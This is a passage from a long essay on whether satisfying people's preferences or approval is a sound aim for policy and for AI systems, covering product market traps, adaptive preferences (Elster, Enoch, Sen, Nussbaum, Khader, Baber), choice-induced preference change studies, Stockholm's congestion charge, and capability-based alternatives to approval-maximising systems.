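| Average amount non-users would pay for all participants to quit | $67 | $39 |

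The first and third rows are consistent because they compare different things. The average TikTok user would be $59 worse off after quitting alone but $28 better off if everyone quit together, so being off TikTok is worth about $87 more to that user when everyone else is off it too. When the researchers asked users why they stayed on a platform they would rather live without, the most common reason was fear of missing out.

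A general dislike of technology companies, or of seeing other people stare at their phones, is unlikely to explain the result, because when the researchers repeated the experiment with navigation and map apps, users placed a large positive value on having them around. Some students may still have had a particular dislike of social media. Participants put the chance of the mass Instagram deactivation happening at about 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less. The results concern students and a four-week break on one campus, so they are weaker evidence about what people would pay to abolish a platform permanently. In a separate survey about luxury brands, where no money was at stake, 44% of people who had bought such goods for themselves said they would prefer a world without them.

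*Product market traps in social media* (2026) defines a product market trap as a situation in which many people feel pressure to use a product because others do, even though they would prefer it not to exist. This can happen without anyone making a mistake. A student who keeps using TikTok may meet all of Hausman's conditions for treating choices as evidence of welfare. But her choice is evidence only that using TikTok is better for her than quitting alone, because she can't choose for everyone to quit.

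Workers in the invented city could be in a similar position. Suppose each of them accepts Saturday shifts because those who refuse lose promotions to those who accept. A system that infers preferences from choices would conclude that they like working on Saturdays, and might schedule more Saturday shifts. If the city asked them about banning Saturday shifts for everyone, most might support the ban. Here a stated preference is the better guide, as long as the question is about a rule that covers everyone. Harsanyi's exclusion of external preferences would also have to be applied carefully, since a worker who wants her colleagues to have Saturdays off may want it mainly for her own sake.

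### Preferences as a target for AI

AI alignment is the project of making AI systems act reliably according to human values. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that the field relies too heavily on preferences. They use "preferentist" for a cluster of views, including the view that a system serving many people should maximise the satisfaction of their combined preferences. A system that maximises a city's approval rate is a simple example of this approach.

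Part of their case concerns how AI systems learn what people want. A common model assumes that people usually choose what they prefer but sometimes make random errors:

$$P(c) \propto e^{\beta U(c)}$$

Here $P(c)$ is the probability that a person chooses option $c$, $U(c)$ is how much they expect to value it, and $\beta$ measures how consistently they choose what they value. DeepMind's researchers used this formula for their simulated voters, with two options and a $\beta$ of 1.4, but replaced $U$ with payouts relative to endowments. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that real errors are often systematic. For instance, people dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and they misjudge very high and very low probabilities.

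Choices also cannot reveal preferences without some assumption about how people make mistakes. Reversing the sign of both $\beta$ and $U$ leaves every probability in the formula unchanged. A resident who reliably picks what she likes best therefore makes the same choices as one with the opposite tastes who reliably picks what she likes least. The choices alone do not rule out the second description, although nobody believes it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling errors as a result of limited time and attention, which would give more weight to decisions people have thought about longer.

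Another objection is that some values have no common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. That person may prefer neither option and still not consider them equally good. A system that assigns each option a single number has to rank one above the other or treat them as equal, and either would misrepresent the person's view.

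Preferences also leave out people's reasons. Suppose two residents want cheaper evening buses, one to attend a class and the other to get home safely after a late shift. If the city moves the class online, the first may stop caring about the buses while the second cares as much as before. A system that recorded only their preferences could not predict this difference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and that a system needs to model those values and reasons to handle new situations in ways people would endorse.

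They propose that each AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, negotiated and agreed on by the people with a stake in it. A system that sets fares might have to keep every district reachable at night and explain each fare increase. Residents' approval would then matter when they set or revised the standards, but the system would no longer try to maximise it. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, applies the idea to hospitals, where nurses may focus on holistic care and doctors on accurate diagnosis. A system trained on the two professions' combined preferences could blur this difference, which matters to patients.

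Fumagalli and Harsanyi were not writing about AI, but their arguments suggest a way to defend preference satisfaction. Fumagalli argues that it can still be possible to identify informed preferences when people choose inconsistently, because researchers can combine several kinds of evidence. For example, they can ask factual questions to check whether people understood their options, or use eye tracking to see which options they looked at. Harsanyi presents a harder challenge to critics, arguing that judging a competent adult's good by a standard other than that adult's own preferences imposes other people's values on them. He finds it hard to imagine what an argument for the superiority of those values would look like.

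The challenge applies most directly to Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and their colleagues, who want AI systems to use "thick" models of value. These models would distinguish things most people recognise as values, such as love and community, from fads and addictions. The group acknowledges that this work is still mostly theoretical and says it would not dictate which values anyone should hold. However, somebody would still have to decide whether a resident's attachment to long weekends is a value or a habit.

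Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that the people affected would themselves agree on the standards. But people can also agree to standards out of ignorance or malice, so the objections to relying on stated preferences apply to that agreement. Li adds that processes for reaching such agreement depend on the available social infrastructure and could worsen existing inequalities.

The case against preferences is strongest where a system must weigh very different things against one another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that systems can learn from preferences in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value off against another. The investment game was such a task, because players had only coins to compare. A working-time rule affects people's income, their health and their evenings with their children, and a yes in the yearly survey does not show whether or how a resident weighed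 them.

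## How preferences adapt to what is available

The yearly survey also doesn't record how residents came to want what they want. In the invented city, complaints about the expensive evening buses may have faded without the service improving. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster gave the account of such changes that most later writers start from, and coined the term "adaptive preference" for their result.

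### The fox and the grapes

Elster takes his model from a fable by La Fontaine. A starving fox sees ripe grapes on a high trellis and wants to eat them. He can't reach them, so he says they are too green.

On Elster's reading, the fox wants the grapes but finds that he cannot have them. Wanting something out of reach is unpleasant, and the discomfort fades as his desire does. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes this change as an unconscious reaction to the painful conflict between desire and circumstance.

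The fox doesn't decide to stop wanting the grapes. Elster says that the process works "behind his back", so the fox notices only that the grapes no longer appeal to him. If a researcher asked him why he left, he would say that the grapes were sour, not that he couldn't reach them.

The fable is slightly misleading, as the philosopher Richard Holton points out in his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book. The fox wrongly believes the grapes are sour, but he could have stopped wanting them without believing anything false. Harsanyi's method of correcting preferences for false beliefs would work only in the first case. If a resident has persuaded herself that the old evening buses were always late, the city can show her the records, and she may want the buses again. But if she has lost interest in going out at night, there is no error to correct, and her preference looks informed.

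### Elster's challenge to utilitarianism

Utilitarians hold that the right policy is the one that produces the most total welfare, and many measure welfare by how far people get what they want. Suppose they must divide the grapes between the fox and a badger who likes them. If the badger gets them all, the fox loses nothing by this measure, because he thinks the grapes are sour. But he thinks so only because he was convinced he would never get any. In the chapter *Sour grapes*, Elster concludes that it is then difficult to defend the division by appealing to the fox's preferences. In an earlier version of the chapter, *Sour grapes* (1982), he directs the challenge at every variety of utilitarianism.

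The challenge applies to social choice theory as well as to utilitarianism. Social choice theory is the formal study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Elster (1986) describes it as taking those preferences as given and assuming that the available options do not affect them. The fox is a counterexample to that assumption, and so is anyone in the city who stopped wanting evening buses because of the fares.

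Holton finds two separate complaints in Elster's argument. One is that satisfying people's wants may give policy-makers no guidance. If people could adapt to anything, every policy would end up satisfying them equally. Suppose approval in the city would settle at 80% with cheap evening buses and also at 80% without them. A system that maximises approval would then have no reason to run the buses.

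The other complaint is that satisfying an adapted preference isn't good enough, because the fox would have been better off with the grapes, however well he copes without them. A utilitarian can reply that the fox's frustration counts for as long as it lasts. But the frustration is temporary, and the faster he adapts, the less of it there is to count, while he never gets the grapes.

### Changes that look like adaptation

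Suppose a resident used to sing in a choir across town. When the evening fares went up, she decided to take up painting at home, and she worked at it until she preferred it to singing. Elster calls this character planning, and he thinks much better of it than of adaptation. The painter shaped her desires to match what she wanted to want, as a Stoic or a Buddhist might, whereas a blind drive changed the fox's. Elster also expects character planning to make people value their available options more, while adaptation tends to make them think less of the options they can't have. Adaptation also tends to go too far, so the fox may end up despising grapes when it would have been enough to stop craving them.

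Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster doesn't fully explain the difference between the two processes. Both have causes, so calling one "purely causal" doesn't distinguish them. The problem with adaptation can't be that it is unconscious either, since hardly anyone consciously cultivates hunger or a wish for sleep. Colburn proposes that an adapted preference has an explanation the person necessarily doesn't know about, and he thinks this is also why it threatens her autonomy.

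Bovens (1992) argues in *Sour grapes and character planning* that a new preference formed through character planning fits with the person's other preferences, while one formed through sour grapes does not. The painter can give reasons for liking painting that agree with the rest of her tastes. The fox still likes sweet fruit and has changed his mind only about this bunch.

These differences are hard to measure. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, observes that Elster's claim about running down and building up doesn't translate into ordinary utility theory, which has no absolute zero point. If the fox used to prefer grapes to berries and now prefers berries, he may think less of grapes or more of berries, but his ranking is the same either way.

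People can also come to prefer what they have by trying it. Mongin discusses Elster's example of a farmer who has worked in the city and returns to the country. He may prefer the farm because he has learned from living both lives, or because he is used to it. An observer would find it hard to tell which. Elster classes both learning and habit as changes that do not reverse. By contrast, an adapted preference forms because an option is closed, so it may change back if the option reopens.

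Manipulation occurs when someone deliberately changes another person's desires. The bus company would have manipulated people if it had advertised quiet nights at home to stop them complaining. The fox was not manipulated, because nobody put the grapes out of reach to change his tastes.

Finally, people can adapt emotionally to a loss and still want what they lost. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, cites research on people who have had a colostomy, an operation after which waste leaves the body through an opening in the abdomen and collects in a bag. Patients with a permanent bag are happier than they had expected to be, and happier than patients who have one temporarily, but they would still rather live without it. A survey that measured only contentment would not reveal that preference.

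### Enoch's comparison test

Enoch, a moral and legal philosopher, proposes a way to tell resignation from adaptation. His example is a teenager with some talent for music and philosophy. She most wants to compose great music, with philosophy her second choice and law her third. She later realises she is nowhere near talented enough to be a composer, and she becomes a philosopher.

Suppose a woman most wants to be a great composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer, and she finds that she cannot become a great composer. If she chooses philosophy over law, she is taking the best option left, because she preferred philosophy to law all along. She has adapted only if she would now choose philosophy even if she could become a great composer. More generally, a preference for A over B is adapted only if the person would now choose A even with B available. A fox who cannot reach the grapes and leaves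 to find a duller meal, knowing that the grapes are sweet, has not adapted, because he would still choose the grapes if he could reach them.

Enoch uses "adaptive preference" more broadly than Elster does, including changes that people bring about consciously. He sees some truth in Elster's contrast between adaptive preferences and character planning but thinks it is too simple. He also applies the idea of adaptive preference to choices, consent and commitments to principles.

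A preference can pass the test without being adaptive, because people may also change their minds when they learn about an option's drawbacks. If the fox could reach the grapes only by an exhausting climb, he might sensibly leave them alone while still preferring grapes to no grapes, other things being equal. The teenager might similarly learn that a composer's life can strain friendships. Enoch therefore expects clear cases of adaptation to be rarer than people suppose.

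Cost matters in the city too, because the evening buses still run but have become expensive. A nurse who says she doesn't want to take the bus at the new fare may want evening buses as much as ever. To find out whether her preference has adapted, the city would have to ask whether she would want to take the bus at the old fare.

Someone who has learned from experience that she likes staying in would also pass the test, since she would stay in whatever the buses cost. The test therefore identifies people who are merely resigned, but separating adaptation from learning requires evidence about causes. The test also relies on people's ability to judge options they can't have. Mongin is uneasy about assuming this ability in general, and the teenager may have little idea how she would choose if she had a great composer's talent.

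### Do people come to like what they chose?

Psychologists have studied a related change in the laboratory since 1956, when Jack Brehm ran the first free-choice experiment. In a typical version, a participant ranks 15 items, such as art prints, chooses between the ones she ranked 7th and 9th, and then ranks all 15 again. On average, the chosen item moves up and the rejected one moves down, and researchers call the increase in the gap between them the "spread". The traditional explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts or actions conflict. On this account, anything good about the rejected print conflicts with the decision to reject it, so the participant comes to like it less.

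Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that the spread between chosen and rejected items can appear even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a participant has always preferred a Monet to a Chagall, but hastily ranks the Chagall 7th and the Monet 9th. When asked to choose between them, she will probably take the Monet and then rank it higher the second time. The researcher would conclude that choosing the Monet made her like it more, when she had only corrected a mistake in her first ranking.

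The same problem affects an experiment that Egan, Santos and Bloom published in 2007. They had four-year-olds choose between two items, A and B, and then between the rejected item and a third, C, all of which the children had rated equally. Children who had picked A over B then picked B over C only 37% of the time, and the researchers took a figure below 50% as a sign that rejecting B had made it less attractive. But a child who picks A over B probably has one of three orders of preference: A-B-C, A-C-B or C-A-B. B ranks above C in only one of these, so we should expect children to pick B about 33% of the time even if their tastes never changed.

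Chen and Risen then ran two experiments with art prints. Half of the participants ranked the prints, made their choice, and then ranked the prints again, as usual. The others made their choice after both rankings, so it could not affect the result.

| Experiment | Participants | Average spread, choice before second ranking | Average spread, choice after second ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 2.20 places | 1.75 places |
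| Second | 100 | 1.94 places | 0.94 places |

The figures in the last column can't be an effect of choosing, because those participants had not yet chosen. In the first experiment the two groups did not differ reliably. In the second, where participants knew they would receive the print they chose, choosing seems to have added one place to the spread, but the result fell just short of statistical significance.

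Other researchers have since redesigned the experiment to avoid the problem. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 such studies with 2,191 participants. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and no evidence that selective publication explained it. Individual results vary, and *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* reports no such effect when participants compared the items directly. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, show that Chen and Risen's theorem is incorrect as stated, although they can recover part of it. Even so, Chen and Risen were right that researchers need to control for what a choice reveals about existing preferences.

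Johansson and colleagues (2013) avoided the problem by asking people to choose the more attractive of two faces and then secretly swapping the faces, so that people believed they had chosen the one they had rejected. When the same pair came up again, participants picked the originally rejected face more often, and they also rated it as more attractive. They had first preferred the other face, so their existing preferences can't explain the change.

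Together these results are good evidence that choosing something, or believing that one has chosen it, makes people like it somewhat more. They aren't evidence that people discover benefits through use, since participants rank the prints again within minutes. Some of the change could still come from learning. Lee and Holyoak (2024) connect the effect with "value refinement". On this kind of explanation, people who have to choose think harder about the options and get a better idea of how much they like each one. To separate this from dissonance, researchers could have some participants study a pair of prints just as carefully and then receive one of them at random.

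The experiments are only indirect evidence about the fox, because it never chose to go without grapes. The city's residents didn't choose the evening fares either, but many voted for the charter, and they may come to like its results because they voted for it. If so, approval should rise more among those who voted for the charter than among those who voted against it but have had the same fares and working hours.

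### The first days of a new policy

Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, compared how people viewed three scheduled changes in the days just before and just after each took effect. The changes were San Francisco's ban on plastic water bottles, Ontario's ban on smoking in certain places, and the start of Donald Trump's presidency of the United States.

People rationalised all three changes more once they had taken effect, meaning that they saw them in an exaggeratedly positive light. Laurin preregistered one of the three studies, recording its plan in advance. Other findings in the paper support the proposed mechanism and count against alternative explanations.

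These studies are closer to the fox's situation than the free-choice experiments are, because a person can't do much about a ban already in force. Learning or newly discovered benefits are also unlikely to explain the results. San Franciscans already knew the ban was coming, and a few days without plastic bottles would not have taught them much about its effects, so adaptation is the most natural explanation.

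However, a change over a few days may not last, and people can see advantages in a ban while still wishing it were gone. Researchers could ask the same people a year later whether they would vote to repeal it, which would show whether their preference had changed or only how they described the situation. They could also survey a similar city that had postponed its ban, to check whether something else in the news that week had affected people's views.

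### Stockholm before, during and after the trial

Support for Stockholm's congestion charge changed over the years. According to *The Stockholm congestion charges*, drivers paid €1 to €2 each time they crossed the boundary of the inner city on a weekday between 6:30 and 18:30, up to €6 a day. In *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, the transport researcher Jonas Eliasson compares six surveys that asked people how they would vote in a referendum on the charge. The figures exclude undecided respondents.

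| Survey | Stage | Would vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2004 | Trial planned | 43% |
| Autumn 2005 | Shortly before the trial | 34% |
| April 2006 | Fourth month of the trial | 53% |
| December 2007 | A few months after the charge became permanent | 65% |
| 2010 | Charge well established | 67% |
| 2011 | Charge well established | 68% |

The 34% figure is for the whole county, while the 43% comes from a poll of city voters taken at about the same time. In Eliasson's surveys, support was only about 3 points higher in the city than in the county, so differences in the area surveyed can't explain the later rise.

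Stockholm's residents may have voted for congestion charging because they had discovered its benefits. Traffic across the charging boundary fell by about 22%, and congestion fell by 30–50%. The director of the campaign group Transport & Environment gave this explanation after the referendum. In the group's report, *Stockholm votes 'yes' to congestion charging*, he contrasts Stockholm with Edinburgh, where people voted before any charge took effect and clearly rejected it.

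Eliasson found that people who believed the charge worked were much more likely to support it. But that belief became only slightly more common when the trial started, and by 2010 it had returned to roughly its 2004 level, while support stayed high. Support also rose among people who thought the charge had no effect on congestion, more than tripling from its lowest point. Among drivers who paid often, support rose from 15% to 53%. People's discovery of the charge's benefits can therefore explain only a small part of the change in support.

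People may also have learned that the charge did less harm than they feared. Before the trial, many expected crowded trains, jams on the ring roads and technical failures, but none of these happened. Eliasson thinks this helped a little but could hardly have produced such a large and lasting rise in support in every group, including people without cars.

Some of the evidence fits Elster's description of a change that people don't notice. In spring 2006, drivers' reports of how much less they were driving implied 5–10% fewer car trips across the boundary, but private trips had fallen by about 30%. People were also poor at remembering their earlier opinions. In the 2006 survey, 29% of respondents said they had become more positive about the charge that year, but when researchers asked in late 2007 about the same period, only 13% said so.

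A change in the public argument remains a possible explanation alongside adaptation. Opponents had attacked the charge as a broken election promise, and the referendum weakened that complaint. Politicians then earmarked the revenue for a new road, and every party came to accept the charge. The share of newspaper articles that were positive about it rose from 3% to 42%. Eliasson prefers the explanation that few people had a settled view of congestion charges at first, so they based their opinions on related issues such as taxes or the environment, and the debate changed which issue came to mind. Hess and Borjesson's explanation, that people tend to support whatever is already in place, is closer to adaptation.

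The referendum was close to a real-life version of Enoch's test. The authorities had switched off the charge before the vote, so residents could drive into the centre for free and could vote to keep it that way. Anyone who had merely resigned herself to the charge had good reason to vote no, but a majority voted to bring it back. Most of the yes voters therefore seem to have really preferred the charge by then, whatever had caused that preference.

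To find the cause, researchers would have needed to interview the same people before and after the trial, along with people in a similar city without a charge at the same times. Eliasson compares Stockholm with Helsinki and Lyon, which had no charge. Attitudes there were similar to those in Stockholm before its trial, and the main difference he found was that Stockholmers had lived with the charge. This is good evidence that living with a charge increases support for it, but the increase may come from learning about the charge or from adapting to it.

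### Explaining the city's rise in approval

Approval in the invented city rose by 25 points in five years. In Stockholm it rose by 34 points from its lowest level, and people's beliefs about the benefits explained little of that rise. The 25-point rise alone is therefore weak evidence that life in the invented city has improved.

The city could start by checking whether approval rose most among the people who gained most. Suppose the system now gives shift workers two weeks' notice of their hours instead of three days'. If the longer notice explains the rise, approval should have risen much more among shift workers than among pensioners. If it rose equally in both groups, as support did across very different groups in Stockholm, something else probably caused it. The city should also compare residents' answers with records of how much notice workers get and how often households run out of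 money.

The city needs a different approach for evening buses, because the service hasn't improved and it isn't clear why people stopped complaining. The city could ask residents whether they would prefer the present service to evening buses at the old fare. It could then bring back the old fare for a year in randomly chosen districts and see who starts using the buses.

| Why a resident stopped complaining | What she says about buses at the old fare | What she probably does when the old fare returns |
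|---|---|---|
| She resigned herself to the loss | She wants them | Takes the bus straight away |
| She adapted | She doesn't want them | Stays in at first, then gradually starts going out |
| She planned a change of tastes | She doesn't want them and can explain how she changed | Mostly keeps to her new interests |
| She learned that she prefers staying in | She doesn't want them and can compare both ways of living | Stays in |

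The predictions in the last column are rough. Habit could keep an adapted resident at home for the whole year, and she would then look like someone who had learned that she prefers staying in. She could also start going out because her friends had, whatever she thought of the buses. The city would learn more by interviewing the same residents every year from the start, since Stockholm's surveys suggest that people asked in the fifth year would misremember what they wanted in the first.

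A system that only maximises approval has little reason to run this trial. If residents had adapted, the cheap buses would make some of them want evenings out again, and they would start complaining when the fare went back up. The city would probably have to require the trial in the charter.

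## Judging adapted preferences by what a good life requires

Bringing back the old fare could show which residents had adapted to losing the evening buses. The city would learn less from this about a district that never had evening buses, because people there have no earlier preference to recover. If they grew up poor, they may never have thought of a night across town as something for them.

In *The Standard of Living*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1985) describes a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made content. Sen thinks happiness is valuable, but he denies that this person is doing well. People can learn to be happy without something and still value it.

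Sen argues that counting satisfied desires instead of happiness doesn't solve the problem, because wanting something takes hope. People whom society has treated badly may not dare to want what others want as a matter of course. They avoid disappointment by wanting only what they can get, but the things they don't let themselves want may still matter to them. Sen would rather know what they would value on "serious and fearless reflection".

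The distortion is worst in comparisons between people. Suppose the city's system can spend money in only one of two equally large districts. In the poor district, 85% of residents approve, although many households skip meals. In the richer one, 70% approve, and the rest complain about bus fares. Spending can raise approval by at most 15 points in the poor district and 30 in the richer one, so maximising approval can favour cutting fares in the richer district, where residents already have enough to eat.

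Sen's best-known evidence comes from a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. According to the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2000), in *Women and Human Development*, 45.6% of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", but only 2.5% of widows did, although widows in India tend to have worse health and nutrition. She adds that privileged people can feel unusually discontented when they lose the care they are used to, so the widowers' discontent may explain some of the gap. Sen (2002), in *Health*, similarly notes that people in the Indian state of Kerala live much longer than people in the state of Bihar but report more illness.

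People can also under-report illness because they don't know they have it. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared people's own reports of high blood pressure and lung disease with diagnostic tests and found that the reports substantially understated both. But high blood pressure often has no symptoms, so many of these people had probably never been diagnosed. The Indian figures are good evidence that self-reports can mislead anyone comparing rich and poor, but weaker evidence that the poor have learned to expect little.

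### Nussbaum's list

Nussbaum met women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who were severely malnourished and whose village had no reliable clean water. They had known no other way of living and did not think of themselves as malnourished. They had apparently felt no anger about their conditions until a government programme set out to raise their awareness. After the programme, they washed more often, protected their food from flies, and pressed the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Their discontent had also risen sharply, so a system that judged the programme by approval would probably have cancelled it.

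Unlike Elster's fox, these women had not given up an earlier desire. Nussbaum, like Sen, counts lifelong habituation as adaptation too. She also thinks Elster condemns too many preferences. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she sees nothing wrong with having given up that ambition. Other people may give up on political equality in a similar way, so we can't distinguish the two cases by looking at how the preferences formed. She argues that we need a view about what people are entitled to.

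Her own view takes the form of a list of central capabilities. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something of value. The ten items are:

- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason, which includes planning one's own life
- affiliation with other people
- relationships with other species and nature
- play
- control over one's environment, which includes political participation and property

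Nussbaum's list is meant to guide constitutions. It sets out what citizens can demand from any government and leaves them to decide what else makes a life good. *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy, and uses the list to identify them. When a society chooses its basic principles, it should disregard a habitual preference to go without an item on the list but count an equally habitual preference to have it.

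Nussbaum treats the list as open to dispute. She tests it against moral intuitions about a life worthy of human dignity, and gives people's informed desires a supporting role. She gave property rights little place in early versions, but more after hearing how much women in India wanted land in their own names. Scandinavian colleagues persuaded her to add the item on other species, but some South Asian participants thought it frivolous when people were suffering. She considers the matter unresolved.

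Nussbaum also points out that women who have learned to read do not want to become illiterate again. Elster expects adapted preferences to reverse more easily than learned ones, so she takes this as a sign that the women value reading because of what they have learned, and not merely out of habit. The sign is not conclusive, because residents of the city might refuse to give up their long weekends merely out of habit. Nussbaum anticipates the worry that any regime could justify itself by the desires it had produced. She replies that some desires, including those for food, health, security and the use of reason, are fairly permanent features of human beings that culture can blunt but not remove. This reply works well for clean water, but less well for the items that people from different cultures dispute.

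### Asking the people concerned

The philosopher Serene Khader gives a narrower definition in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She counts a preference as adaptive only if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, formed under conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably change if the person could examine it under better conditions. A well-fed monk's decision to fast may be bad for his health, but it doesn't meet this definition because deprivation didn't produce it.

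Khader wants development workers to investigate such preferences together with the people who have them, because outsiders easily misread them. For example, a woman who eats last and least in her household may value her health a great deal but give up food to avoid a beating. A visitor who concluded that she didn't value her health might lecture her about nutrition, which would be useless. Outsiders can also mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for a bad one.

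People also rarely adapt in every part of their lives. Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln that never promoted women and paid them less than men for heavier work. Jayamma did not protest this, or object when her husband spent his wages on himself and left her to support the children. Yet she firmly defended her bodily integrity, so deprivation had not damaged her judgment in general.

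### The best of bad options

Nussbaum thinks Jayamma lacked a sense that her employer and her husband were wronging her. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, calls this highly speculative and offers a simpler explanation. Jayamma could see how things went for women like her, and she concluded that she had no chance of a better job. Baber ranks her options like this, with the best at the top:

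1. A better job, without frustration
2. The present job, without frustration
3. The present job, with frustration

Jayamma could not get the best option, so she settled for the next best by not dwelling on the injustice. She would have taken a better job at once if someone had offered it. Similarly, a woman may stay with a violent husband because she would otherwise be homeless. She is still badly off, even though she prefers the marriage to homelessness.

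Baber's argument depends on her definition of a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another after due deliberation and with all the relevant information. On this definition, people can prefer things they never think about. A student who has never heard of Sanskrit may sign up for Spanish and still prefer Sanskrit. Likewise, the women in Andhra Pradesh preferred clean water all along and needed information about how to get it. Baber concludes that the theory that welfare consists in satisfied preferences explains why such women are badly off, since they aren't getting what they prefer.

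This is a strong defence of that theory, but it doesn't help a city that relies on approval. If Jayamma had answered the yearly survey, she might well have approved of her working conditions. To find the preference Baber has in mind, the city would have to offer her a better job or ask whether she would take one. This is similar to Enoch's test, which is based on what people would choose if the lost option were available.

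Baber, Khader and Nussbaum could all support equal pay at the kiln. They are more likely to disagree about a woman who knows she could have a better job but refuses it because she thinks paid work is improper for a wife. Baber believes real cases of adaptation are less common than many writers suppose, but she allows that people can be misinformed about values as well as facts. She could therefore say that this refusal doesn't reveal the woman's preference. But then someone has to decide which values are mistaken, which is very close to what Nussbaum does with her list.

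*Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* (2009), a study of young people who had rejected higher education, distinguishes between adapting the means of achieving well-being and adapting its ends. A school-leaver who gives up on university may still be looking for interesting work by another route. One who no longer hopes for interesting work has lost more, although both would say in a survey that they don't want a degree.

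### Is adaptation the problem?

Donald Bruckner defends adaptive preferences in a 2009 paper. According to Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010), Bruckner considers such a preference rational if the person would endorse it after examining it, however she came by it. In an example of Breakey's, Amy's parents force her to practise tennis relentlessly because they hope to get rich from her talent. As an adult, free of them, she loves the game. Taking tennis away would harm her, even though she came to love it through coercion.

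Breakey argues that giving up a hopeless desire is often wise, because it spares people disappointment and frees their time for things they can achieve. He distinguishes this from resignation, in which people keep the desire but have learned that nothing they do makes any difference, or that their happiness doesn't matter. The downtrodden people Sen describes often seem closer to resignation. If so, they still want something they lack, and we can recognize this without overruling their preferences.

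Bruckner's test works well for the resident who took up painting when she could no longer afford to travel to her choir. If she would endorse painting on reflection, she has good reason to carry on, and the city should not push her back into the choir. Her contentment is a much weaker reason to keep evening fares high for everyone else. Breakey is likewise wary of giving adapted preferences certain roles in politics, even when they are good reasons for the people who hold them. The test is also less reassuring when someone's standards have adapted along with her desires, since a widow who has always believed that food is for other people may endorse her own hunger even after thinking hard about it.

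Dale Dorsey argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017) that if adaptive preferences are bad, adaptation isn't what makes them bad. Imagine two women who refuse treatment for the same illness. One lost interest in doctors because she could never afford them, and the other listened to a persuasive neighbour. If going untreated is bad for them, it is equally bad for both. Nussbaum's list largely fits this view, because it would protect both women's opportunity for treatment and it counts habitual preferences that favour its items. Adaptation can still be important as a warning, because an observer who knows that someone has had to live without doctors has a reason not to take her lack of interest as evidence that she is fine.

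That warning can silence people if it is applied carelessly. Many disabled people say that their lives are good and that they would not choose to be otherwise. In *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), Elizabeth Barnes objects to dismissing what they say as adaptation. Those who dismiss it assume that being disabled makes a life worse, which these people deny from experience. The same reasoning would let a hostile society dismiss gay people who say they are glad to be gay.

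Barnes's objection applies when people say they would keep their disability even if they could lose it, and an expert whose list of what a good life requires includes bodily health decides that they can't mean it. It does not apply to the colostomy patients Enoch discusses, because they report the loss themselves: they are happy but say they would rather live without the bag. Khader's demand for joint investigation offers some protection against experts dismissing what people say, if the investigators are willing to conclude that their own idea of a good life was wrong.

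### The charge of paternalism

Sen's approach gives weight to what people "have reason to value", which may differ from what they do value. The economist Robert Sugden objects to this in *What We Desire, What We Have Reason to Desire, Whatever We Might Desire* (2006). He argues that somebody has to judge what people have reason to value, and a government that makes this judgment could use it to override what they want. Sugden would rather measure opportunity by people's freedom to get whatever they might come to want, including things that others consider worthless.

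Sen answers that people should do the reasoning themselves. He wants individuals to examine what they value and societies to settle priorities through open discussion. For the same reason, he has never adopted a fixed list of capabilities. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004), he accepts listing important capabilities but objects to a single canonical list that theorists draw up without public discussion.

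This makes Sen's approach less paternalistic, but also less definite. People who have learned to want little may not say much in a public discussion, and a majority may decide that a minority has no reason to value something it cares about. Discussion can help with the first problem, since hearing about other people's lives can make someone expect more from her own, but it doesn't guarantee that the majority will listen to the minority.

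Nussbaum does have a list, so she replies instead that governments should secure opportunities and leave people free not to take them. She describes Hamida Khala, a traditional Muslim woman in Pakistan who regretted giving up the veil. When campaigners asked Khala to support making it compulsory for all Pakistani women, she vehemently refused. She wanted to wear a veil without taking the choice away from others.

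If paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good, opening a clinic that nobody has to visit is not paternalistic. The charge has more force if, say, everyone in a poor district votes to close their clinic and share the savings. On Nussbaum's view, a habitual willingness to go without health care should not decide the matter, so the city could keep the clinic open against their wishes. She can answer the charge of paternalism by saying that the residents' children need the clinic too, and that poverty may have made the cash hard to refuse. But the city would still be overriding an actual choice, so it could not defend itself by saying that it had only added an option.

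### A system directed at capabilities

An AI system could pursue capabilities instead of approval. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, offer a mathematical model of what it would mean for such a system to benefit someone. They start from Sen's idea that resources are useful only for what a person can do with them:

$$b = f(x;\, s, c)$$

Here $x$ stands for a person's resources, $c$ for her characteristics, such as her health and skills, and $s$ for social conditions, such as roads and customs. The function $f$ is the way she uses her resources, and $b$ describes the resulting life as a list of what she manages to do and be. A bus pass is of little use to someone who can't climb the steps of the bus, or whose family forbids her to travel alone.

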